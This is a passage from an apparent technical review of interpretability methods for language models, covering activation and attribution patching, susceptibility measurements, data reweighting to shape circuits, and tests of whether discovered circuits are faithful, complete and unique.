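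A poor approximation can also produce a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang built circuits for the name task in Qwen2.5-0.5B from estimated connections. On a faithfulness score where higher is better, plain attribution patching reached 0.27, integrated gradients 1.64 and the five-step correction 1.76. But on the same task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients scored 3.29 and the correction only 2.15. More accurate estimates of separate effects do not guarantee a better circuit, because the components of a circuit act together.

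### A patch as a source in a linear-response equation

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez describe weak perturbations and patches with the same equations. They treat a patch as a source: a vector J added to the residual stream at one layer and one token. If the response is linear, the resulting change at a later layer and token is

GJ

where the matrix G depends on both locations. Physicists call such an object a Green function. The change in an output metric is

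s · J

where s is the gradient of the metric at the place of the patch. Luick's C_Δ is the length of GJ when J is a small fraction of a token's own vector, pointing towards zero. Attribution patching uses s, with J equal to the full difference between two runs.

The equations predict that doubling a small source J doubles its effect, and that the effect of two small sources together is the sum of their separate effects. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested both predictions on a prompt about European capitals, at the final token after layer 7 of a GPT-2-style model. They measured the change in the logit difference between "Madrid" and "London".

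The nonlinearity measure is the gap between the actual change and the linear prediction, divided by the prediction. The superposition error is the gap between the change from a joint perturbation and the sum of the changes from two separate ones, divided by that sum. For example, if the separate perturbations change the logit difference by 0.3 and 0.5, and the joint perturbation changes it by 0.7, the error is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

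Both measures stayed mostly below 0.20 over the plotted range of sizes. The 0.20 line is a visual guide on the graph, not a threshold derived from the theory, and the test covered only one location. At other locations, the gradient sometimes predicted the response well but sometimes failed because the response was strongly nonlinear or too weak to compare.

They also tested whether a response can be passed on in stages. They added the change measured at an intermediate layer to the same layer in a fresh run, then compared the response in later layers with the original. The error was lowest for medium-sized perturbations and rose for large ones. The test is informative only if the change added is the linear estimate. Adding the full measured change at every token would recreate the perturbed state exactly, so the later response would match the original in any model, linear or not.

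The experiment closest to activation patching used 20 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". At the final token after layer 10 of GPT-2 small, it added a multiple of the difference between the two prompts' residual stream vectors. The gradient closely predicted the change in the logit difference over the range of multiples tested.

This seems to contradict Nanda's finding that gradients work badly for the residual stream. Depth is the likely explanation, because GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and little computation remains after layer 10 to make the response nonlinear. Zhang and Wang's measurements in the same model support this. They estimated how quickly the curvature changes along a patch, and got 0.065 in the first layer and 0.0001 in the last. Luick's perturbation enters before the first layer, where the gradient predicts the effect of a full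 patch least reliably.

Adding the full difference replaces the final token's vector with the one from the other prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the new capital then usually had about the same rank as it did with the other prompt. Late in the model, this is almost guaranteed because the prediction depends mainly on that vector.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also propose two methods they have not tested. One works backwards from a desired change in behaviour to the patch that would cause it, and the other uses responses in a small model to choose patches for a larger one.

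### Which method to use

The choice depends on the question and on how many patches it requires.

| Question | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which later tokens does a token affect, and at what depth? | Luick's measurement | Vary ε and the direction of the perturbation |
| Which of a few hundred heads and MLPs change the answer? | Activation patching | Patch in both directions |
| Which of many thousands of neurons, positions or connections change the answer? | Attribution patching, followed by exact patches of the largest estimates | Patch a random sample as well |
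| Do two components work only together, or replace each other? | A joint patch | Compare it with the separate patches |
| Which connection carries an effect? | Path patching | Hold the other routes fixed |

Experimenters should generally use exact patching to decide which components belong in a circuit whenever they have enough compute. For the heads and MLPs of a model like Gemma-2-2B, this takes 236 runs per prompt pair, which is practical. Gradients are for searches too large to do exactly. A small gradient is not enough to exclude a component, because saturation can make the gradient small even when the component matters.

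If a weak perturbation and a full patch disagree, an experimenter can make them comparable by using the same direction and readout for both. On Luick's sequences, this would mean replacing a token's embedding x with

x + t(x′ − x)

where x′ is the embedding of another token, and measuring the logit difference as t goes from 0.001 to 1. The slope near t = 0 gives the attribution estimate, and t = 1 gives the full patch. A curve that starts flat and then steepens suggests saturation at the starting point. If it starts steep and levels off, the gradient overestimates the patch. A curve that rises and then falls back suggests that other components compensate for the larger change.

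## Measuring the response to small changes in the training data

Luick's measurement and activation patching both change a model's activations but not its weights. A second family of response measurements estimates how the weights would respond to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for language models in *Structural Inference*. They call a component's response its susceptibility to that change in the data.

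### Defining susceptibility

Let q be the distribution of the training data and q′ some other distribution, such as computer code only. The perturbed distribution is a mixture of the two:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Retraining on every mixture would take far too much computation. Baker and colleagues instead consider all settings of the weights near the trained ones, and give each setting w a probability that falls as its loss rises:

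p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_h(w)) × prior(w)

Here L_h(w) is the average loss on q_h, n is the sample size, β controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the prior keeps w close to the trained weights w*. Changing h changes the loss and therefore the probabilities.

For a component C, they track the quantity

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

where only C's weights may differ from their trained values. It measures how much the loss rises when that component alone moves. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ:

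χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0

### Why no retraining is needed

Write ΔL(w) for the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Mixing in a little of q′ multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). After renormalising, this factor is, to first order,

1 − nβh(ΔL(w) − ⟨ΔL⟩)

Settings that do worse than average on the new data become less probable, and the others become more probable. The average of φ_C therefore changes by

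−nβh(⟨φ_C ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The bracket is the covariance of φ_C and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

The covariance uses only the original distribution, h = 0. The table shows an invented example with four sampled settings and nβh = 0.1.

| Sample | φ_C | ΔL | Relative weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.105 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.905 |

The covariance is 0.75, so the formula predicts that the average of φ_C will fall by 0.075. Exact reweighting of the samples lowers it from 2.5 to 2.4251, a fall of 0.0749. The same samples work for any other change in the data, because only the ΔL column would differ.

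The susceptibility is a property of this probability distribution over weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether an actual training run would respond the same way.

### Sampling around the trained weights

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step of size s makes the update

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

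The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, and the second pulls the weights back towards w*. With γ = 300, the value Baker and colleagues used, the pull alone would limit each weight to a standard deviation of about 0.06.

To estimate the susceptibilities of a model's heads, an experimenter would:

1. Start several sampling chains at w* and let only one head's weights move.
2. Record the overall loss, and the loss on the data of interest, at regular intervals.
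3. Repeat this for every head, and once more with all the weights free to move.
4. Calculate the covariances and average them over the chains.

The data of interest can be a single token y in a context x, which gives each head one value per token. The average of these values over a dataset should equal the head's susceptibility to that dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this across heads and datasets. They mixed in 10% of the new data, so the two quantities should instead differ by a factor of 10. The fitted factor was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958. Both quantities come from the covariance formula, so the comparison tests whether the estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they predict the effect of training on different data.

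### Expression and suppression

Before interpreting the sign, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens.

| Sign | When a change to the head raises the overall loss, the token tends to become | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Less probable | The head expresses this continuation |
| Positive | More probable | The head suppresses it |

An induction head should therefore have negative values on repeated tokens. Because of the subtraction, "positive" and "negative" are relative to the head's average.

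A head that expresses a token doesn't necessarily raise that token's logit directly. Baker and colleagues compared the heads' susceptibilities with their direct effects on the logits and found almost no relationship.

### Finding a known induction circuit

The method was tested on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier research had identified the model's induction circuit: two induction heads in the second layer, and two previous-token heads and a current-token head in the first. Ablation had shown that the other six second-layer heads mostly help with common word sequences.

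Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and arranged the susceptibilities in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then ran a principal component analysis on each layer to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. They call this approach structural inference.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern |
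|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike, mostly to word boundaries |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

On the second component, every head in the induction circuit had a positive loading and every other head had a negative loading. Tokens at one extreme were mostly repeats of uncommon pairs, and tokens at the other were mostly word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction while the remaining heads suppress it.

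The component is small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so a random split would isolate the right heads in a given layer less than 1% of the time. The result held in all four models trained from different random seeds, and the components hardly changed with new samples of tokens.

The second component's small share of variance matters more for someone who doesn't already know the circuit, because nothing in the analysis identifies that component as a circuit and the first is far larger. The clean separation also depends on first putting all heads on the same scale. Wang and Murfet (2026) found in *Patterning* that the separation was less clear in the raw values.

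Part of the first component may come from how the values are calculated. The estimator combines samples in which one head moves with samples in which all weights move. The second set adds the same pattern across tokens to every head, multiplied by a different constant for each, and putting the heads on one scale removes those constants. An estimator based on a single set of samples would show how much of the 95% to 99% comes from the calculation.

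Even a perfect separation identifies only a group of heads. An experimenter would still need path patching to find which head reads from which.

### Why the values differ from ablation effects

Baker and colleagues also compared each token's susceptibility with the change in that token's loss after zero ablation of the head. In their plots for two heads and two text collections, the correlations were negligible. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide information that ablation does not.

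Part of the reason may be mathematical. Suppose that moving one of a head's weights by −1, 0 or 1 from its trained value raises the overall loss by 1, 0 or 1 respectively. If a token's loss changes by −1, 0 and 1, it depends strongly on this weight but has zero covariance with the overall loss. A token whose loss changes by 1, 0 and 1 has a positive covariance and therefore a negative susceptibility.

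Near a smooth minimum with symmetric samples, a susceptibility mainly reflects the curvature of a token's loss, because the slope cancels out. Ablation is a large change in one direction, so the slope affects its result, as do self-repair and abnormal activations.

Noise is another possible reason, because two unreliable measurements of the same thing can correlate weakly. The comparison therefore needs to include how well repeated susceptibility estimates agree. Neither of the plotted heads belongs to the induction circuit, so the correlation could be higher for heads that do.

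A disagreement about one token is therefore little evidence against either method. Agreement about groups of heads is more informative, because two such different methods are unlikely to produce the same error. For example, the second component separates the induction heads from the heads that ablation had linked to common word sequences. Susceptibilities are thus useful for checking which heads belong together, but poor for checking the size of an ablation effect.

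### Clusters of tokens in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They described each of 780,000 tokens by its susceptibilities for all the heads. They then removed the response that all heads share, which would otherwise have dominated the comparison, and looked for groups of tokens with similar values.

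They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for clusters with low conductance, meaning that few of a cluster's connections lead outside it. If a cluster's connections have a total weight of 100, and those leading outside have a weight of 20, its conductance is 0.2. The search found 510 clusters.

Many of the clusters separate tokens by function. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into different clusters from one used for formatting, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster. Gordon and colleagues examined 30 random clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

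Their explanation is that each token follows its context because of several patterns in the data, and that its susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. Tokens that occur for similar reasons then have similar susceptibilities, if the model has learned those patterns.

In a comparison with another method, sparse autoencoders, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model, so a missing match could reflect a difference between the two models. A match requires only that a feature responds unusually strongly to the tokens in a cluster.

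The clusters stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance stayed well below the value of about 1 for random groups of tokens. New searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The larger models may respond to more patterns, but their weights are also harder to sample.

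All these models learned from the same text, so their agreement may reflect patterns in that text more than a shared internal mechanism. The clusters also group tokens rather than model components, so they don't identify circuits.

### Reweighting the data to change a circuit

A stronger test is to change the training data as the susceptibilities recommend and see whether the model changes as predicted. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If dh is a small change in the data and dμ the resulting change in the tracked quantities, then, leaving out constant factors,

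dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. Inverting it gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

The symbol χ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for tables that are not square or have no exact inverse.

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet applied this to the 3-million-parameter model. According to the equation, reweighting tokens based on their values on the second component should strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on the most induction-like tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models from scratch with each setting.

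With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match repeated tokens more strongly. Models trained on the normal data usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. As a side effect, removing the induction-like tokens changed the model's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets.

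The result confirms that the second component tracks something that matters for the circuit. But the selected tokens are mostly second occurrences of rare terms, and removing those from training should hinder induction no matter how an experimenter finds them. Comparing them with tokens chosen by a simple repetition rule would show what the susceptibilities add.

Wang and Murfet's other experiment is harder to explain this way. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses, using data that also fit a simpler rule, which accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Test sequences such as "))((" show which rule a model has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

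Researchers used susceptibilities to find training examples that should make one rule harder to maintain than the other, then added more examples of each kind. They trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the test sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More examples meant to disadvantage the nesting rule | 0.004 |
| More examples meant to disadvantage the counting rule | 0.497 |

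Both changes to the data shifted the models in the intended direction, but the second did not work the way Wang and Murfet expected. They predicted that it would raise a complexity measure for models that count. Instead, it lowered the measure both for those models and for models that use nesting, and the drop was larger for models that use nesting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

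### Correcting a biased reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the same idea to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The model in this study had 9 billion parameters and learned from 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

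The researchers measured how giving more weight to each training pair, made up of a preferred and a rejected answer, would affect the losses on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. Style favours the correct answer in the Easy part and the wrong answer in the Hard part. They then calculated a multiplier for each pair's weight that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model. About 5% of the multipliers were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

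| Accuracy, % | Normal training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The bias fell sharply, but performance worsened elsewhere. Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points in one safety category, which tests whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. The researchers traced this to 2,112 pairs with a short refusal as the rejected answer. Giving those pairs their normal weight reduced the fall to 13.3 points. The researchers had consulted both benchmarks when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

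The same multipliers raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 points in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Reweighting by answer length alone did much worse than reweighting by susceptibility.

This shows that susceptibilities can guide data selection in a large model. It provides little evidence about circuits, because the tracked quantities were benchmark losses, which were not linked to particular heads. Because the changes were also far outside the linear regime, Wang and colleagues used the theory as a guide to which pairs to reweight and found the strength of the reweighting by trial.

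### Costs and sampler settings

Studying circuits this way requires a separate sampling run for every component. For the 3-million-parameter model, the token-level measurements took 16 A100 GPUs 50 hours, or 800 GPU-hours, whereas Luick needed only one A100 for models about a thousand times as large. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 heads at a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Gemma-2-2B would need 208 head-level runs. The reward-model study tracked only a few losses, so it did not need a run for every component, but it still used about 2,000 hours on newer B200 GPUs.

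The results also depend on the sampler. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is poorly understood. Successive samples resemble each other, and a constant step size introduces a bias that more samples do not remove. The settings have also varied between models, with nβ set to 30 in the first study and to 3 or 10 in the Pythia models. Anyone repeating the measurement should vary nβ, γ and the step size to check that the same heads still group together.

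The size of a susceptibility depends on how much q′ differs from q, so a larger value for code than for legal text doesn't by itself mean that a head is more specialised for code.

Murfet and Wang co-wrote all four of these studies, and independent groups have yet to confirm the main results.

### Are the responses reproducible?

Truong raised a further objection in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026). Training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so the same checkpoint can respond differently each time training continues from it. The susceptibility framework does not repeat these continuations, so it cannot compare this variation with the differences between checkpoints.

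Truong measured the response to another kind of perturbation, tripling the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps in one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 97. Truong continued training from each of 114 checkpoints three times with this change and three times without it. Each run with the change had a matching run without it that used the same data in the same order, so only the change in weight decay could make the two differ.

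The response was the difference in the logarithm of the test loss. Truong calculated the share of its variance that came from the checkpoint rather than from chance during continued training.

| Steps after the checkpoint | Share from the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 |

The response was highly reproducible at first, but by 2,000 steps chance accounted for nearly half of the variance. The experiment changed the optimiser instead of the data and tracked the whole model's loss instead of a component's, so it did not test susceptibilities. It does show that a checkpoint's response can be reproducible over a short period and much less so later.

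A similar experiment could test susceptibilities directly. An experimenter would continue training one checkpoint on a slightly changed data mixture, repeat this with several data orders, and estimate each head's φ_C before and after. The measured changes should match the predicted ones in sign and relative size, and differ more between heads than between repeats.

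## Criteria for judging whether a circuit is real

Response measurements and patching experiments can both suggest a circuit, but only further tests can show that the circuit explains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria along with their circuit for the name task (indirect object identification) in GPT-2 small.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. To run C alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside C with an average. They left all the MLPs running, so their scores cover only attention heads. F(C) is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the model runs this way. C ∖ K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

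Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Completeness requires the two to stay alike when an experimenter damages both in the same way. For every set K of components in the circuit, this score should be small:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Minimality requires every component v to matter. For each v, there should be some set K that makes this score large:

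|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

A hypothetical model with three components shows why all three criteria are necessary. Component A adds 4 to the logit difference. Component B is a backup that adds 3.5 only when A is missing. Component D has no effect on the task.

| Components running normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A, B and D (the full model) | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| A and B | 4 |
| B and D | 3.5 |
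| B | 3.5 |
| None | 0 |

A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, with a gap of 0. But removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the model with 3.5, so the incompleteness score is 3.5, almost the whole behaviour. Adding B closes this gap, because the circuit without A then also gives 3.5.

B also passes the minimality test, although removing it from the intact circuit changes nothing. If K contains A, removing B lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0. D fails because removing it makes no difference for any K.

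The circuit for the name task had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, compared with the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87% of that difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit that left out the backup name movers and the heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but knocking out random sets of heads or whole groups of similar heads showed that it was incomplete.

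The larger circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one. A greedy search built K one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score, which reached 3.09. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

Nobody can check completeness exhaustively for a circuit of this size, because even 26 components have about 67 million subsets. A search of some subsets can show that a circuit is incomplete, but not that it is complete. Chen and colleagues, who distinguish AND, OR and ADDER (additive) connections, considered adding a completeness score to circuit search. They decided against it because it is incompatible with greedy searches and would not effectively separate the three kinds of connection.

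A circuit can also meet all three criteria without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested this by ablating one task's circuit and measuring performance on another. Ablating circuits made of attention heads and MLPs harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but only a small fraction of each prompt's neurons recurred across prompts.

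### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which components belong to a circuit, but they don't test claims about what each component computes, such as "this head copies the previous token". Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing such claims by replacing activations in every way that should make no difference if the claims are true.

Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher proposes that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D combines the results. The researcher also proposes that the third number and a fourth component, C, are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. The researcher can replace C's activation with its value on any input.

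The full procedure makes all such replacements together:

1. Choose a reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, choose a random input that agrees with the reference on the feature this component supposedly computes.
3. Repeat step 2 for the components that feed into that one, using the newly chosen input as the reference, until the procedure reaches the model's input.
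4. Take the activations of supposedly irrelevant components from a random input.
5. Measure how much of the model's normal performance survives.

Redwood Research applied this to induction in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using web text on which induction is likely to help. The simple two-head account preserved only 35% of performance. The score rose to 86% when the account also let the induction head match three consecutive tokens, let its queries and values use more of the first layer's output, and gave separate treatment to three heads that attend to repeated tokens. The simple account did similarly badly in later path-patching tests by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

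A low score is evidence against the account as a whole, but a high score does not prove it. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish which one a component detects. It can also miss a component that works against the right answer, since scrambling that component may improve performance and hide errors elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, and that these led the team to stop working on interpretability.

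### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests assume that the circuit is ideal and measure the evidence against that assumption.

| Test | Assumption | What rejecting the assumption shows |
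|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to get the higher score | The circuit does not match the model |
| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Part of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing 90% of randomly added connections would | The connection is unnecessary |

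Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were compiled programs with known circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
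| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, so a circuit can pass because the sample is too small. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens for the equivalence and independence tests.

The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences. A circuit that recovers 99% of the logit difference on every prompt fails because the model always scores higher, but a circuit passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

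Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-task circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every component had an effect of at least 1%. At least part of the difference comes from how they define minimality. Shi and colleagues remove a connection from the intact circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues may first remove other components. A backup, such as component B in the invented example, can therefore look unnecessary under Shi and colleagues' definition but pass under Wang and colleagues' definition.

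Two further tests compare the circuit with random ones. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so their scores were not due to chance. In the removal tests that used token swaps, however, removing the whole model oddly did less damage on these two tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

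### How much the score depends on the test

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, showed how much the name circuit's 87% score depended on details of the experiment. Cutting connections instead of removing whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at positions outside the circuit, also lowered the scores. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, which specified both connections and token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

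The order of averaging can change the percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit appears to recover. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 90% and 500%, which average to 295%.

Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts and took the wide variation as a sign that the circuit did not explain many single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model hardly distinguished the clean input from the corrupted one, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller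 on those prompts. An extreme percentage is therefore weak evidence against a circuit unless the absolute gap is also large.

The correct circuit may depend on the type of ablation, so researchers can't choose an ablation by checking which one finds the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a compiled model that reports what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, which the model needs, so the connection is included. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on compiled models like this one, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly when the reference circuits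 were defined with the same type of ablation as the search.

More recent results show equally large effects in ordinary language models. *CircuitKIT* includes a circuit for the name task with 371 of the 528 components in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test but 0.35 when everything outside it was set to zero. A neuron-level circuit found by a simple gradient method scored 0.89 and −0.35 on the same tests. Replacing negative scores with 0 would have hidden this reversal.

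*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared two ways of running a circuit found as a set of connections. The strict way keeps only those connections. The lenient way keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had found higher scores when they worked with single connections, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

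### Equally good circuits with little in common

If two very different circuits pass the same tests, passing does not show which one the model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

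Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Each chose the right name on every test prompt with all other connections set to zero. They also ran 20 searches without the penalty, each starting from different random values. Those circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy but had only 20 connections in common.

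Accuracy is a lenient measure, however, because a circuit only has to score the right name above the wrong one. Another search method in the same study gave more consistent circuits when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. The two least similar circuits then shared 34% of the connections found in either, compared with 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from using a lenient measure.

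A circuit that works in isolation may also use a method that the full model does not. Chen, Jin and colleagues found one with three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head *lowers* the logits of names it attends to.

The three-connection circuit cuts off the head's queries and keys, so the head should attend equally to every token up to the current one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. This would give the right answer without the name movers that mainly produce it in the full model. Neither study tested this explanation, but checking the head's attention pattern would be easy.

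### Undetermined circuits or one mechanism

One reading of these results is that the circuit is undetermined, because the evidence fits several explanations that the usual tests cannot distinguish. Chen, Jin and colleagues go further and argue that the model has many competing mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use.

Alternatively, different circuits may be samples of the same mechanism. If a signal can travel by several equivalent routes, small differences in the data change which routes a search keeps, but not what the circuit computes.

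*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) is the most careful test of this second reading. In its copying task, a five-word phrase appeared twice among unrelated words, and the model had to predict the word that followed the phrase the first time. The researchers used four groups of words, ranging from rare to very common, and a control group with words drawn in proportion to their normal frequency. They ran three searches for each group in each of the five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

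The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number found in either. This overlap was slightly higher within a word group than between groups.

| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
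| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The differences between groups were statistically reliable but small compared with those between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits of equal size for the same group would share only about 56% of their connections.

The researchers then added the connections found for only one group to a core shared by all five. Connections that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the average benefit to other groups was 81% to 97% as large as the benefit to the group where the search had found them. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three searches.

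The tests' ability to detect a real difference was checked on small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablation had already confirmed that these two rules used different components in six of the models, and the tests found the difference.

The parts that matter for induction were the most stable. Between 85% and 100% of the connections in the route from previous-token heads to induction heads belonged to the core shared by all groups. But on its own, that core recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy. Transfer between common and rarer words was also imperfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer ones, compared with 92% for circuits found with rarer words and tested on common ones. The researchers link this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

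A single mechanism is a less plausible explanation when the form of the prompt changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built variants of the same task that differed in features such as complexity, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of sentence templates in GPT-2 small, although all the prompts tested subject-verb agreement. Low overlap alone would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, but the failed transfers are further evidence of them.

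Both readings may be right in different cases. For prompts of the same form, a single mechanism better explains the differences reported in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found with an overlap penalty are harder to classify because nobody has shown that each works the same way inside the full model as it does alone. For induction, finding a different set of connections matters much less than finding pointer arithmetic instead of the previous-token circuit, because pointer arithmetic would be a different algorithm.

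### Stability across data and settings

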